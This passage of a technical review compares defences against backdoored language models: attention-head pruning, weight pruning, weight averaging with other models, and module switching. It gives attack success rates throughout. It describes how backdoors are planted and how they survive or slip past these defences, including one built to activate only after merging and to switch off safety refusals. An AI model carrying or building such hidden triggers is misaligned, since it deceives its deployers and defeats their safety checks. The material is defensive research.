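| Syntactic | SST-2 | 41.7 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 34.5 | 25.5 |
| Style | SST-2 | 35.4 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 29.5 | 17.8 |

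PURE reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNet and RIPPLe to a low level. It also did so on the other two classifiers, where the ASR for these attacks ended between 8% and 19%. Across all the rare-word tests, clean accuracy was at most 2.8 percentage points lower with PURE than with ordinary fine-tuning. PURE failed against layer-wise poisoning when the attacker had used the defender's dataset, leaving an ASR of 58% on RoBERTa and 76% on DistilBERT.

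Head pruning contributed little to the successes against BadNet and RIPPLe, where the penalty alone did about as well. Pruning alone was erratic. In the first row of the table, the ASR after pruning had a standard deviation of 35 points over five runs, so some runs nearly removed the backdoor and others barely weakened it. Only layer-wise poisoning clearly required both the penalty and pruning.

Pruning produced most of the improvement against the syntactic and style triggers, but these backdoors had less effect to remove. A never-poisoned BERT mislabels 25.5% of negative reviews written in the syntactic pattern, so the backdoor accounts for only about 16 of the 42 points that remain after fine-tuning. PURE removed seven of those 16. Against the style trigger, pruning alone removed eight of nearly 18 points, and adding the penalty made the result slightly worse.

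PURE also makes a clean model more prone to these errors. When Zhao and colleagues applied it to a never-poisoned BERT, the model mislabelled 30.3% of the syntactic reviews and 23.2% of the style ones. After PURE, the backdoored models' error rates were only four to six percentage points higher than these. Much of the apparent surviving backdoor may therefore be damage caused by PURE.

The method took about 2,000 seconds on a desktop graphics card, roughly twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Its main limitation is that the score depends on the start marker. Chat models have no single position from which a classifier reads an answer, so a defender would have to decide which positions to measure. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) adapted PURE to five chat models, where its results were much weaker.

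An attacker might also evade PURE by placing the backdoor in heads that PURE would not prune because they have high variance on clean text. Lyu developed a training method that strengthens a backdoor by making chosen heads concentrate on the trigger, and the same kind of control would presumably let an attacker choose those heads.

### Six ways to choose heads

Chapagain and colleagues tested six other ways of choosing which heads to prune, again using PURE's setting of a poisoned BERT and clean SST-2 reviews. They used the syntactic and style triggers, on which PURE had done least well relative to plain fine-tuning. Most of the six methods stop pruning at the same 85% accuracy threshold and then fine-tune the model.

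Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, both in per cent.

| Method | How it chooses heads | Syntactic trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | Removes none | 91.9 / 41.7 | 92.3 / 35.4 |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | Removes none | 91.5 / 33.4 | 91.3 / 28.2 |
| PURE | Lowest attention variance, plus penalty | 91.6 / 34.5 | 91.7 / 29.5 |
| Gradient | Smallest gradient on clean data | 91.6 / 31.7 | 91.3 / 30.3 |
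| Gradient with sparsification | Same, with a penalty on weight size during training | 92.7 / 33.6 | 91.0 / 31.6 |
| Layer-wise variance | Lowest variance in each layer, from 20% of early heads to 80% of deep ones | 92.6 / 37.4 | 92.5 / 33.0 |
| Random ensemble | At random, to build several pruned models | 92.4 / 37.5 | 92.6 / 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | Usually the lowest variance, sometimes a random head | 92.7 / 35.5 | 92.8 / 28.1 |
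| Bayesian | Lowest uncertainty | 92.6 / 37.4 | 92.6 / 29.5 |

Gradient pruning worked best against the syntactic trigger, and reinforcement learning worked best against the style trigger, with Bayesian pruning next. Chapagain and colleagues don't explain this difference. Zhao and colleagues' floors of 25.5% and 17.8% suggest that the best strategy for each trigger removed about 60% of the syntactic backdoor's effect and about 40% of the style backdoor's.

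Even these results are hard to compare. The figures in the first three rows match those of Zhao and colleagues, who tested on 872 reviews, but Chapagain and colleagues describe testing on a different set of 6,730. So a gap of a point or two between the first three rows and the other six means little, including the one between the best style result, 28.1%, and the 28.2% that a higher learning rate achieved without removing any heads.

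The six strategies share a test set, so comparing them with one another is safer. Against the syntactic trigger, removing heads at random worked as well as choosing them by layer-wise variance or by uncertainty, so those two scores apparently did not help locate that backdoor. Choosing heads by gradient score beat random removal by nearly six points, so that score did help.

Reinforcement learning also seems to add little to a simple ranking. Its results of 35.5% and 28.1% are almost the same as the 35.6% and 27.4% that Zhao and colleagues obtained by pruning the lowest-variance heads in order, so its occasional random choices apparently made no difference.

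### The ToxScreen test on chat models

Hughes and colleagues tested whether pruning chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters damages a backdoor before it damages general ability. They applied five strategies to every backdoored model in ToxScreen, removing either attention heads, feed-forward layers, the smallest weights across the whole model, the smallest weights within each layer, or randomly chosen weights. They ran each strategy at four sparsity levels, removing 0%, 10%, 50% or 90% of the candidate heads, layers or weights. They describe no retraining after pruning.

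They measured ability with MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 0.25. The unpruned models averaged about 0.58.

Hughes and colleagues report that models kept about 75% of their MMLU score after losing half their attention heads or feed-forward layers. Random guessing would earn more than 40% of the original score, so the last column below shows how much of their above-chance score the models lost.

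| Backdoor behaviour | Removed at 50% sparsity | ASR | MMLU | Share of ASR lost | Share of above-chance MMLU lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Attention heads | 21% → 10% | 0.43–0.45 | About 50% | About 40% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Feed-forward layers | 21% → 7% | 0.43–0.45 | About 65% | About 40% |
| Complying with harmful requests | Single weights | 21% → 2% | 0.30 | About 90% | About 85% |
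| Writing in a strongly negative tone | Heads or feed-forward layers | 46% → 26% | 0.44 | About 45% | About 40% |

Removing feed-forward layers gave the clearest separation between backdoor behaviour and ability. It cut compliance with harmful requests by about two-thirds, while the models lost about two-fifths of their measurable ability. Removing attention heads also reduced the backdoor behaviour more than ability, but by a smaller margin. Pruning single weights almost eliminated the backdoor behaviour but left models that scored only slightly better than guessing. For the negative-tone backdoor, the attack success rate and ability fell together.

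The starting ASR of 21% is an average over all the models with this backdoor, and many of the backdoors were weak. In the same benchmark, the models with the strongest backdoor of this kind at each size complied with between 0% and 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger. Some of the 21% is therefore compliance that doesn't depend on the trigger, and part of the fall to 7% may be unrelated to the backdoor.

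At 90% sparsity, MMLU accuracy fell to 0.24, which is chance level. The attack success rate of the negative-tone backdoor rose to between 61% and 81%, higher than before pruning. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor persists, and sometimes grows stronger, as the model degrades.

### Scoring a broken model

The rise at 90% sparsity may not be a backdoor effect. A model often produces repetition or fragments after losing 90% of its heads, layers or weights without retraining. To score the negative-tone backdoor, Hughes and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether each response was "over-the-top negative, doom-and-gloom, or dramatically pessimistic". They required a yes-or-no answer and did not ask the judge whether the response made sense. A small judge might label broken text as strongly negative because it is plainly not "calm, neutral, or professional", the alternative in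 the instructions.

The same damage lowers the score for harmful compliance, because the judge counts a response only if it carries out the harmful request, and gibberish does not. A model that can no longer write usable instructions gets a low ASR whether or not its backdoor survives. Two broken models, one for each behaviour, could therefore produce opposite results even if pruning had removed their backdoors equally well.

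With other scoring rules, damage to the model can instead raise the ASR. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that produced only random characters would have an ASR of 100%. A damaged two-label classifier assigns wrong labels, some of which match the attacker's target. When Zhao and colleagues made PURE's penalty too strong, for example, accuracy fell and the ASR rose.

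One way to separate these effects is to prune a never-poisoned model in the same way and score it on the same triggered prompts. If its responses also count as strongly negative 70% of the time, the figure measures damage from pruning. Zhao and colleagues ran this kind of control for PURE and found that the treatment itself raised the baseline. Hughes and colleagues could run it too, because they trained a matched clean model for every configuration. Until someone does, the results at 90% sparsity provide little evidence about backdoors. The results at 50% are more informative, because those models could still answer many exam questions.

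### A backdoored search retriever

Magnitude pruning has also failed to remove a backdoor from a language model that ranks documents instead of writing text. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) backdoored a search agent's retriever, the component that picks documents for a chat model to read. When a question contained the word "author", the retriever returned irrelevant passages, and the agent's answers got worse.

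As a defence, they set the smallest 30% of the weights in the retriever's linear layers to zero. They then fine-tuned the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for 5 to 30 epochs (passes through the data), keeping the removed weights at zero. The table gives the F1 score of the agent's answers for two question sets. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The first number is for clean questions and the second is for triggered ones.

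| Retriever | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 54.0 / 25.6 | 72.4 / 46.7 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.5 / 25.5 | 70.6 / 47.5 |
| After 30% pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 / 25.5 | 71.7 / 47.6 |

A successful defence would have raised the second number, the triggered score, almost to the first. Pruning changed it by less than one point on either set, even though Xu and colleagues report results for the training length that gave the best triggered score. Fine-tuning without pruning did equally well, so pruning added no measurable benefit.

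This may be because a weight's size comes mostly from its original training. Suppose poisoning changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.53. The backdoor depends on the extra 0.03, but magnitude pruning scores the weight by the full 0.53 and keeps it. Pruning more than 30% would eventually remove such weights, but also much of the model's ability, as in the ToxScreen test. A score based on activations or gradients might have found more of the backdoor, but Xu and colleagues did not test one.

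### How localised backdoors are

Hughes and colleagues based their test on a general argument for pruning. A model learns its general skills from huge and varied data, so many overlapping pathways support each skill. It learns a backdoor from a small set of similar examples, which might affect only a few components. If so, it should be possible to disable the backdoor by pruning and leave most skills intact.

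The evidence for pruning is strongest for backdoors that switch off refusals. In ToxScreen, these were the only backdoors that structured pruning weakened faster than it reduced general ability. *Backdoor Collapse* also supports this with ablation tests that evened out the attention of one head at a time in a poisoned chat model. The ASR fell most for heads in layers 5 and 11. Li, Han and colleagues weakened similar backdoors by suppressing about 0.1% of neurons, though they first searched for inputs that acted like the trigger.

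Refusals may be a special case. Hughes and colleagues measure refusal along a single direction in the model's internal representation, so a backdoor that suppresses refusals may only have to push the model away from that direction. A backdoor that makes the model write negatively has to affect word choice throughout the answer, and probably relies on the same components as ordinary writing. But part of the advantage in ToxScreen could come from the scoring. Writing a usable answer to a harmful request takes skill, so a damaged model would fail at it even with its backdoor intact.

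Rare-word backdoors in small classifiers also seem at least partly localised, since particular heads attend mostly to the trigger and removing them restores accuracy. The evidence for this is weaker for syntactic and style triggers. Even the best head-pruning strategies left at least a third of the backdoor's effect, and some of the scores used to choose which heads to prune did no better than chance.

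Even a localised backdoor can be hard to find. Lyu could identify the captured heads by comparing clean and triggered inputs. Zhao and colleagues pruned using clean text alone, and the same kind of backdoor survived in some runs and almost disappeared in others. The location can also move. In *Backdoor Collapse*, planting a second backdoor in the poisoned model shifted the heads that mattered most for the first one from layers 5 and 11 to layer 7 and, to a lesser extent, layer 4.

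## Averaging a suspect model with other models

A defender who prunes has to find the parts of the network that a backdoor uses. Merging avoids that search. The defender collects several models of the same architecture, averages each weight across all of them, and uses the result in place of the suspect model. Developers were already merging models to raise accuracy or combine skills when Arora and colleagues proposed it as a backdoor defence in 2024. If the suspect model has weights W_p and the n − 1 other models have weights W_1 to W_(n−1), the merged model has weights

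W′ = (W_p + W_1 + … + W_(n−1)) / n

Averaging the models needs no training or data, and the merged model is no larger or slower than the suspect one. Merging often also improves accuracy, which is why Arora and colleagues called the extra security a "free lunch".

### Dilution

Suppose that all n models began from the same pre-trained weights, W_0, and that their makers fine-tuned them for the same task. A model's task vector is its weights minus W_0. It consists of a part s that every model acquired and a part u_k that only model k has. The average is then

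W′ = W_0 + s + (u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n) / n

Averaging the weights of n models preserves any change they all share, so their shared ability keeps its full strength. A change that only one model has, such as a backdoor an attacker planted in the suspect model alone, shrinks to 1/n of its size.

A weakened backdoor can still work, because the attacker's label only has to score slightly higher than the correct one for the model to choose it. Suppose a film review contains the trigger, and let the margin be the score for the attacker's label minus the score for the correct one. In a clean model the margin is −2, so the model chooses the correct label. The backdoor adds 6, giving the suspect model a margin of 4. After merging with n − 1 clean models, the margin is −2 + 6/n.

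| Models merged (n) | What the backdoor adds | Margin | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Attacker's label |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Attacker's label |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Tie |
| 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Correct label |

The defender needs more models to cancel a stronger backdoor. If the backdoor added 12 instead of 6, the tie would come at six models. Margins also vary across real inputs, so the attack success rate should fall gradually as the defender adds models.

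This example assumes that a model's scores depend linearly on its weights, so that averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the outputs. That isn't true of a transformer, in which each layer processes the output of the one before. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, analysed a slightly more realistic case, a network with two layers and no activation function. If W₁ and W₂ are the pre-trained layers and ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes that planted the backdoor, the backdoor's effect on the output is

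B = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁

Averaging this network with a clean one halves W₂ΔW₁ and ΔW₂W₁ but quarters ΔW₂ΔW₁, because both of its factors are halved. The team found this last term much smaller than the others and left it out of their analysis. Where it matters, it makes the backdoor fade faster than 1/n. They also simulated 1,000 two-layer networks, with and without activation functions. Averaging two backdoored networks moved the output away from both backdoors and kept it close to the pre-trained behaviour. The networks had random weights, so the results are only weak evidence about trained language models.

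Better evidence comes from *Fuse to Forget* (Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava, 2023), which fine-tuned BERT models on film reviews and taught each one a shortcut. In some reviews, the presence or order of artificial tokens determined the label, much as a rare-word trigger does. When two models with different shortcuts were averaged, the merged model largely lost both and still classified ordinary reviews well. An average of six models, each with its own shortcut, scored about as well as guessing on the shortcut tests and slightly better than the individual models on ordinary reviews. Training a single model on all the data removed fewer of the shortcuts, so the averaging itself made a difference.

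### One clean partner or a whole pool

Arora and colleagues trained one clean BERT classifier on SST-2 film reviews and five backdoored ones, each with a different trigger. Four of the triggers were a rare word, an inserted sentence, a syntactic pattern and word substitution. The fifth, from the BITE attack, was a set of ordinary words that the attack makes more common in training examples with the attacker's label. Poisoned examples made up 20% of the backdoored models' training data. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

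| Trigger | No defence | Merged with one clean model | All five backdoored models merged | All five plus the clean model | Benign floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Syntactic | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Word substitution | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| BITE | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

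Merging a backdoored model with one clean model still left an attack success rate (ASR) of between 35% and 66%. Merging all six models lowered the range to between 4% and 48%. The average was then 23.1%, against an average benign floor of 18.4%, so the merge removed about 94% of what the backdoors had added, compared with about 57% for the single clean model. All of the merged models classified about 93% of clean reviews correctly, slightly more than the backdoored models did.

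Zaman and colleagues needed to average only two models to remove their shortcuts, perhaps because the shortcuts were weaker. They trained each model for one to three passes through the data and stopped once it followed its shortcut more than 95% of the time.

Arora and colleagues then merged pools of the same kind on three other datasets and averaged the results over the same five attacks. In QNLI, a model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

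| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, merged | Benign floor | Share of the backdoors' effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 95.0 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 94% |
| OLID (offensive language) | 96.8 | 50.5 | 42.4 | 85% |
| AG News (news topics) | 91.0 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 99% |
| QNLI (questions and answers) | 98.9 | 26.5 | 15.4 | 87% |

On OLID, most of the attack success rate (ASR) that remains after merging comes from ordinary classification errors. The QNLI result is worse than a direct comparison with OLID's ASR suggests, because the inserted-sentence and word-substitution attacks each stayed more than 17 points above the rate expected from ordinary errors. Merging changed average clean accuracy by one point or less on every dataset, and raised it on OLID.

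### Partners that contain backdoors of their own

In the SST-2 tests, merging five backdoored models gave a safer model than merging one backdoored model with a clean one, because each backdoor was diluted more. Each of the five backdoors shrinks to a fifth of its strength, compared with half in a merge of two. A model with a syntactic backdoor has never learned to react to the rare word "tq", so it behaves like a clean model on a review containing "tq" and weakens the rare-word backdoor in the merge. All five attacks targeted the same label, "negative", so the merge did not depend on the backdoors favouring different answers.

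This protection fails if several models share a trigger. If k of the n models have the same backdoor, the margin in the toy example becomes −2 + 6k/n. In a pool of six, one copy of the backdoor gives a margin of −1 and has no effect, two copies give a tie, as one copy among three does, and three copies make the merged model choose the attacker's label. When Zaman and colleagues merged two models that shared one shortcut and each had another of its own, the shared shortcut survived with only a small loss of accuracy, while the others mostly disappeared. Li, Arora and colleagues likewise report that when some models share a backdoor, averaging performs only as well as it would with a smaller pool. This is one reason they take each module from a single model instead of averaging.

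Two models can share a trigger without any coordinated attack. Arora and colleagues note that people may unknowingly publish backdoored models after training on a poisoned public dataset. If several people fine-tune on the same poisoned dataset, their models will look like independent candidates for merging but contain the same backdoor.

### Partners from other sources

A defender often knows what task a model performs but not what data it was trained on. To test whether merging works without that knowledge, Arora and colleagues merged each backdoored SST-2 model with clean models trained on longer reviews from IMDB, Yelp and Amazon. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

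| Clean partners | Rare word | Inserted sentence | Syntactic | Word substitution | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.5 | 99.4 | 83.9 | 89.9 | 64.3 |
| Amazon | 78.0 | 23.9 | 55.6 | 68.8 | 52.2 |
| Yelp and Amazon | 22.3 | 6.2 | 35.6 | 44.7 | 45.9 |
| IMDB, Yelp and Amazon | 13.1 | 5.1 | 30.1 | 36.9 | 42.9 |

Three partners from other datasets lowered the average ASR to about 26%, almost as low as the pool of six SST-2 models. Clean accuracy fell by one to two points, to about 91%. Using the IMDB model as the only partner barely lowered the ASR for the rare word or the inserted sentence, so the choice of partner matters as well as the number. Perhaps the IMDB model separated positive from negative less strongly on these short reviews. In the toy example, a partner like that would bring the −2 closer to zero, leaving the backdoor less to overcome.

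The team next downloaded eight sentiment classifiers from Hugging Face without knowing how anyone had trained them. Some were built for tweets and one for poems, but all used the same version of BERT. The team merged a backdoored model with every pair of the eight, which gave 28 combinations. The ASR fell substantially, and against the BITE attack it came close to the floor.

Training length also affects how well merging works. Arora and colleagues trained clean and backdoored models for three, six or nine passes through the data and merged them in pairs. The defence was weakest when the backdoored model had trained for nine passes and the clean one for three, which left an ASR of 67.3%. Longer training probably makes the backdoor's contribution larger, so halving it achieves less. Merging more models compensated for this. In 200 random combinations of the clean model and all five backdoored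 ones, with different training lengths, the merged models' ASR stayed close to the floor.

The share of poisoned data mattered less. With the full pool, the ASR for word substitution was 26.8% when 1% of the training data was poisoned and 32.0% when 20% was.

More elaborate merging methods brought little improvement. Fisher merging gives more influence to the weights that matter most to each model's predictions. TIES merging discards small changes and resolves conflicts where one model increased a weight and another decreased it. On SST-2, the average ASR was 23.1% for the plain average, 23.5% for Fisher merging and 22.8% for TIES. When the other models were trained on different datasets, TIES did worse than the plain average.

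### Larger models and generated text

Arora and colleagues repeated the SST-2 and QNLI tests with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B as classifiers. They fine-tuned them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. On SST-2, the merged models had an ASR between 3% and 21% for the first four triggers and about 38% for BITE. Nearly all of these figures are below the floors for BERT. On QNLI, the ASR was between 7% and 20% for the first four triggers, and 32% and 42% for BITE. Arora and colleagues report no floors for the larger models, so it is unclear how much of the ASR was due to ordinary error.

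Three further tests used instruction-following models, and each merged one backdoored model with one clean model. In the content test, the attack succeeds if a reply mentions McDonald's. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a 2023 competition whose organisers published backdoored language models that produce a set string when given a trigger phrase. Arora and colleagues had no details of how the organisers had made these models.

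| Backdoor | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | ASR, merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges text as positive when it contains a trigger phrase | 15% | 92% | 18% |
| Produces a set string (Trojan Detection Challenge) | 0% | 98.5% | 2% |
| Mentions McDonald's | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.2% |

The McDonald's test is weak evidence because the attack hardly worked even before merging. Merging with one clean model was enough against the other two attacks, although it had failed on BERT. The attack that outputs a set string may have been easier to stop because it succeeds only if the model gets the whole string right. If merging lowered the chance of each correct token to 80%, a string of ten tokens would appear only about 11% of the time. This can't explain the other result, where the model only has to choose between two labels. The attacker's training may have produced a weaker change there.

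The team measured the general ability of the Trojan Detection Challenge models on four benchmarks. WinoGrande and PIQA test common sense, LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions.

| Model | WinoGrande | PIQA | LAMBADA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 56.4 | 72.5 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| Backdoored | 54.9 | 67.4 | 50.0 | 45.3 |
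| Merged | 55.7 | 70.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 |

The backdoor had made the model less capable, and merging the model with a clean one recovered roughly half of the loss. The merged model was still less capable than the clean model on every benchmark.

### Merges that keep both behaviours

Developers who merge models to combine skills want the opposite of dilution. If one model can write code and another can translate, each skill is present in only one model, and a plain average would halve both. They therefore often add the task vectors at a higher strength:

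W′ = W_0 + λ(τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n)

where τ_k is the task vector of model k. Setting λ to 1/n gives the plain average. Setting it to 1 keeps every skill at full strength, along with any backdoor. According to *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), an attacker can put a backdoor into such a multi-task model by contributing a single compromised component, without any access to the merging process.

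A backdoor can also survive an ordinary merge. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, fine-tuned one model on clean examples of an emotion-recognition task and another on backdoor examples, then merged the two. The merged model classified 92% of clean texts correctly and responded to the trigger 83% of the time. They conclude that merging affects a backdoor in the same way as any other ability.

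This result seems to contradict the "free lunch" claimed by Arora and colleagues, but it fits the dilution argument. Only two models were averaged, so the backdoor kept half its strength, and it came from a model fine-tuned entirely on backdoor examples. Arora and colleagues also found that two models were often too few.

Chen, Sun and colleagues then varied what the two models had in common. When they merged a model trained on clean data and some backdoor examples with a partner trained only on clean data, the ASR fell from 72% to 8%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93% to 92%. Next they reversed the roles, merging a model trained on backdoor examples and some clean data with a partner trained only on backdoor examples. After merging, the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy had fallen from 93% to zero. So merging can also erase a useful skill if the suspect model has it and the partner doesn't.

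### Training a clean partner

A defender who can't find suitable partners can train one. In the method that Chen, Sun and colleagues propose, the defender takes the original pre-trained model and fine-tunes it on a small set of clean examples, about 10% of the training data. LoRA keeps this cheap, because it writes the correction to each weight matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices and trains only those. The defender then merges this clean model with the suspect one:

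W′ = t·W_clean + (1 − t)·W_suspect

Raising t can substitute for adding more models to the average. By the dilution argument, setting t to 0.75 reduces the backdoor to a quarter of its strength, as averaging four models would. It also gives the suspect model's useful skills only a quarter of the weight, so the clean model must have learned them too for the merged model to keep them.

The second part of the method does not change the weights. For each input, the defender asks another language model for background information and adds it to the prompt, hoping that evidence against the attacker's answer will override the backdoor. Chen, Sun and colleagues describe both parts as information conflicts.

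They tested four language models, and the table shows the results for Llama-2-7B on SST-2. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent. The CBA attack requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. ROME and MEMIT edit the weights directly, as BadEdit does, and the last row is layer-wise poisoning.

| Attack | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Merge only | Merge and added evidence |
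|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 91.4 / 100.0 | 94.1 / 100.0 | 92.9 / 8.9 | 93.8 / 7.5 |
| BadEdit | 71.8 / 100.0 | 88.7 / 4.6 | 82.7 / 3.8 | 84.0 / 3.3 |
| ROME | 68.2 / 100.0 | 91.2 / 5.2 | 77.3 / 4.9 | 80.5 / 3.7 |
| MEMIT | 70.4 / 100.0 | 90.1 / 0.0 | 83.3 / 9.1 | 84.5 / 9.3 |
| Layer-wise | 86.9 / 73.8 | 91.0 / 3.5 | 91.1 / 2.7 | 89.4 / 1.7 |

Merging accounted for nearly all of the defense's effect. Adding evidence without merging left an attack success rate of more than 70% for every attack in the table. CBA is the clearest case for merging, because clean fine-tuning did not weaken it at all. Against the other attacks, fine-tuning was about as effective as merging. Fine-tuning also restored much more accuracy to the models that the attackers had damaged by editing, since a merge keeps part of the damage.

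Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, developed the method further. They replaced the linear average with spherical interpolation, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc:

W′ = [sin((1 − t)φ) / sin φ]·W_suspect + [sin(tφ) / sin φ]·W_clean

where φ is the angle between the two sets of weights. When the angle is small, as it usually is for two models fine-tuned from the same start, the two factors are almost exactly 1 − t and t, so the result is close to a linear average. For the added evidence, *Lethe* uses dictionary definitions of keywords in the prompt.

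With both parts, the ASR was below 10% in every classification test. On DeepSeek-R1 7B, *Lethe* reduced the CBA backdoor's ASR from 100% to 1.2% on the emotion task. It was less effective against DTBA, which spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation. DTBA's ASR fell from 75% to 16% on DeepSeek-R1 and from 38% to 8% on Llama-2. Preparing the merged model took 20 to 35 minutes, compared with more than 150 for ordinary fine-tuning. Many of the figures are the same as in the 2024 study, so *Lethe* is not an independent replication.

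The choice of merging method mattered more here than in Arora and colleagues' experiments. On Llama-2, linear and spherical averaging did equally well overall, and TIES did worst. Against BadEdit on the emotion task, TIES left an ASR of 22.5% and reduced clean accuracy to 52.6%.

Chen, Sun and colleagues also applied *Lethe* to two never-poisoned models, which changed the models' clean accuracy by less than one point. They also tested an attacker who anticipates the defence by training a clean model and subtracting it from the backdoored one in advance. Across five models, *Lethe* still reduced the ASR of these attacks to between 9% and 15%.

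These results leave open whether the merge is necessary. In the 2024 emotion test, the clean partner had an attack success rate of 6% and a clean accuracy of 93% before merging, while the merged model had 8% and 92%. A defender with that partner could have used it alone. Merging would be worthwhile if the suspect model had skills that the small clean dataset could not teach, but merging dilutes those skills along with the backdoor.

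### A backdoor that merging switches on

Merging can activate a backdoor as well as fail to remove one, because an attacker can build a backdoor that does not work until somebody merges the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models*, tested such a backdoor on three chat models with between 8 and 9 billion parameters. Before merging, each backdoored model refused every harmful request in the test, with or without the trigger. After a merge with safe models, it complied with most of the harmful requests that contained the trigger.

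They tested the plain average as a defence, and also task vectors added at full strength. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the merged model answered.

| Models merged | Plain average, with trigger | Full strength, with trigger | Full strength, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% | 95.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 95.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 95.0% | 0% |
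| 6 | 0% | 95.0% | 24.2% |
| 7 | 0% | 93.3% | 92.5% |

With plain averaging, the backdoor was almost fully effective with two or three models, largely gone with five, and absent with six or seven. With full-strength merging, the backdoor remained effective regardless of the number of models. With seven models, the merged model had lost all its safety training and complied just as readily without the trigger.

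This backdoor violates the linearity assumption. If a model's scores were linear in its weights, averaging models with negative margins would always give a negative margin. But here each model refused the triggered requests on its own, and the average of two or three of them complied. The dilution argument still holds for larger pools, where each model contributes too little to matter.

A small merge can leave a defender worse off than not merging. Testing the suspect model beforehand does not help much. One detector could barely distinguish harmful requests with the trigger from those without it in the backdoored models, but it separated them well after merging. Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the merged model as well as its components.

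### What the free lunch requires

Merging two models often leaves a working backdoor and can even activate one. Li, Arora and colleagues estimate that averaging typically needs three to six models. Without the trigger, the defender can't tell when they have added enough. But clean accuracy hardly falls as more are added, so the defender has less reason to stop early than when pruning, and can use every suitable model they find.

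The models being averaged must have the same architecture and, in practice, the same pre-trained starting weights. Two networks that started from different random weights can learn the same task with their neurons in a different order, so averaging them mixes unrelated neurons. When Zaman and colleagues moved a trained model's weights towards random ones, its accuracy fell to chance. The models must also perform the same task, or merging will weaken task performance along with the backdoor. A pre-trained model that hasn't learned the task is therefore a poor choice, unless the defender retrains the merged model.

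These conditions are easiest to meet for common tasks on popular models. Hugging Face hosts plenty of BERT sentiment classifiers, and Chen, Chen and colleagues count more than 160 merged derivatives of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. However, merged models may share an ancestor, and if that ancestor had a backdoor, several partners could contain it. A company that has bought a single model fine-tuned for its own documents may have no partners, in which case it would have to train one with clean data.

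Merging is most useful to someone who has several models for one task and doesn't fully trust any of them. If they trusted one, they could often use it by itself. In the Trojan Detection Challenge test, for example, the clean model used in the merge had a lower attack success rate than the merged model and scored higher on all four benchmarks.

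## Replacing or subtracting selected parts of the weights

Averaging a suspect model with just one other model often weakens a backdoor without disabling it. Some more selective methods build a new model by taking each module whole from one of the source models. Others estimate which weight changes carry the backdoor and subtract only those.

### Why swapping can break a backdoor

Suppose poisoning has trained an early module to produce a signal when the trigger appears, and a later module to turn that signal into the attacker's answer. Averaging the weights with another model's weakens both modules but leaves them in place, while replacing either module stops the trigger from producing that answer. The replacement can come from a model with its own backdoor, as long as that model's modules use a different signal.

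In the two-layer network from the previous section, the backdoor's effect on the output was W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁. If the defender takes layer 1 from backdoored model i and layer 2 from backdoored model j, what remains is

B_ij = W₂ΔW₁(i) + ΔW₂(j)W₁ + ΔW₂(j)ΔW₁(i)

Averaging halves the first two terms of each model's backdoor, whereas swapping keeps one of those terms at full strength and deletes the other. In the last term, model j's altered second layer now receives input from model i's altered first layer, and those two layers were never trained together.

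Li, Arora and colleagues prove that the two possible swaps move the output, on average, at least as far from the backdoored models' outputs as averaging does. The proof amounts to the triangle inequality, ‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖, where a and b are the differences that the first and second layers make to the output. This guarantee is weak, so the case for swapping depends on experiments. An output can move away from both backdoored models' outputs and still give the attacker's answer, and the proof leaves out ΔW₂ΔW₁, the term that best matches the idea of a path through two altered modules.

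### Module switching step by step

Li, Arora and colleagues divide each transformer layer into six modules: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention part, and the input and output matrices of the feed-forward part. The text classifier RoBERTa-large has 24 layers and so 144 modules. A switching pattern assigns each of these positions to one of the available models, and the defence works as follows:

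1. Write rules that score a pattern. A pattern loses points when connected modules come from the same model, whether they sit in the same layer, in consecutive layers or at either end of a skip connection. It also loses points for drawing too heavily on one model, and gains points for varying the arrangement between layers.
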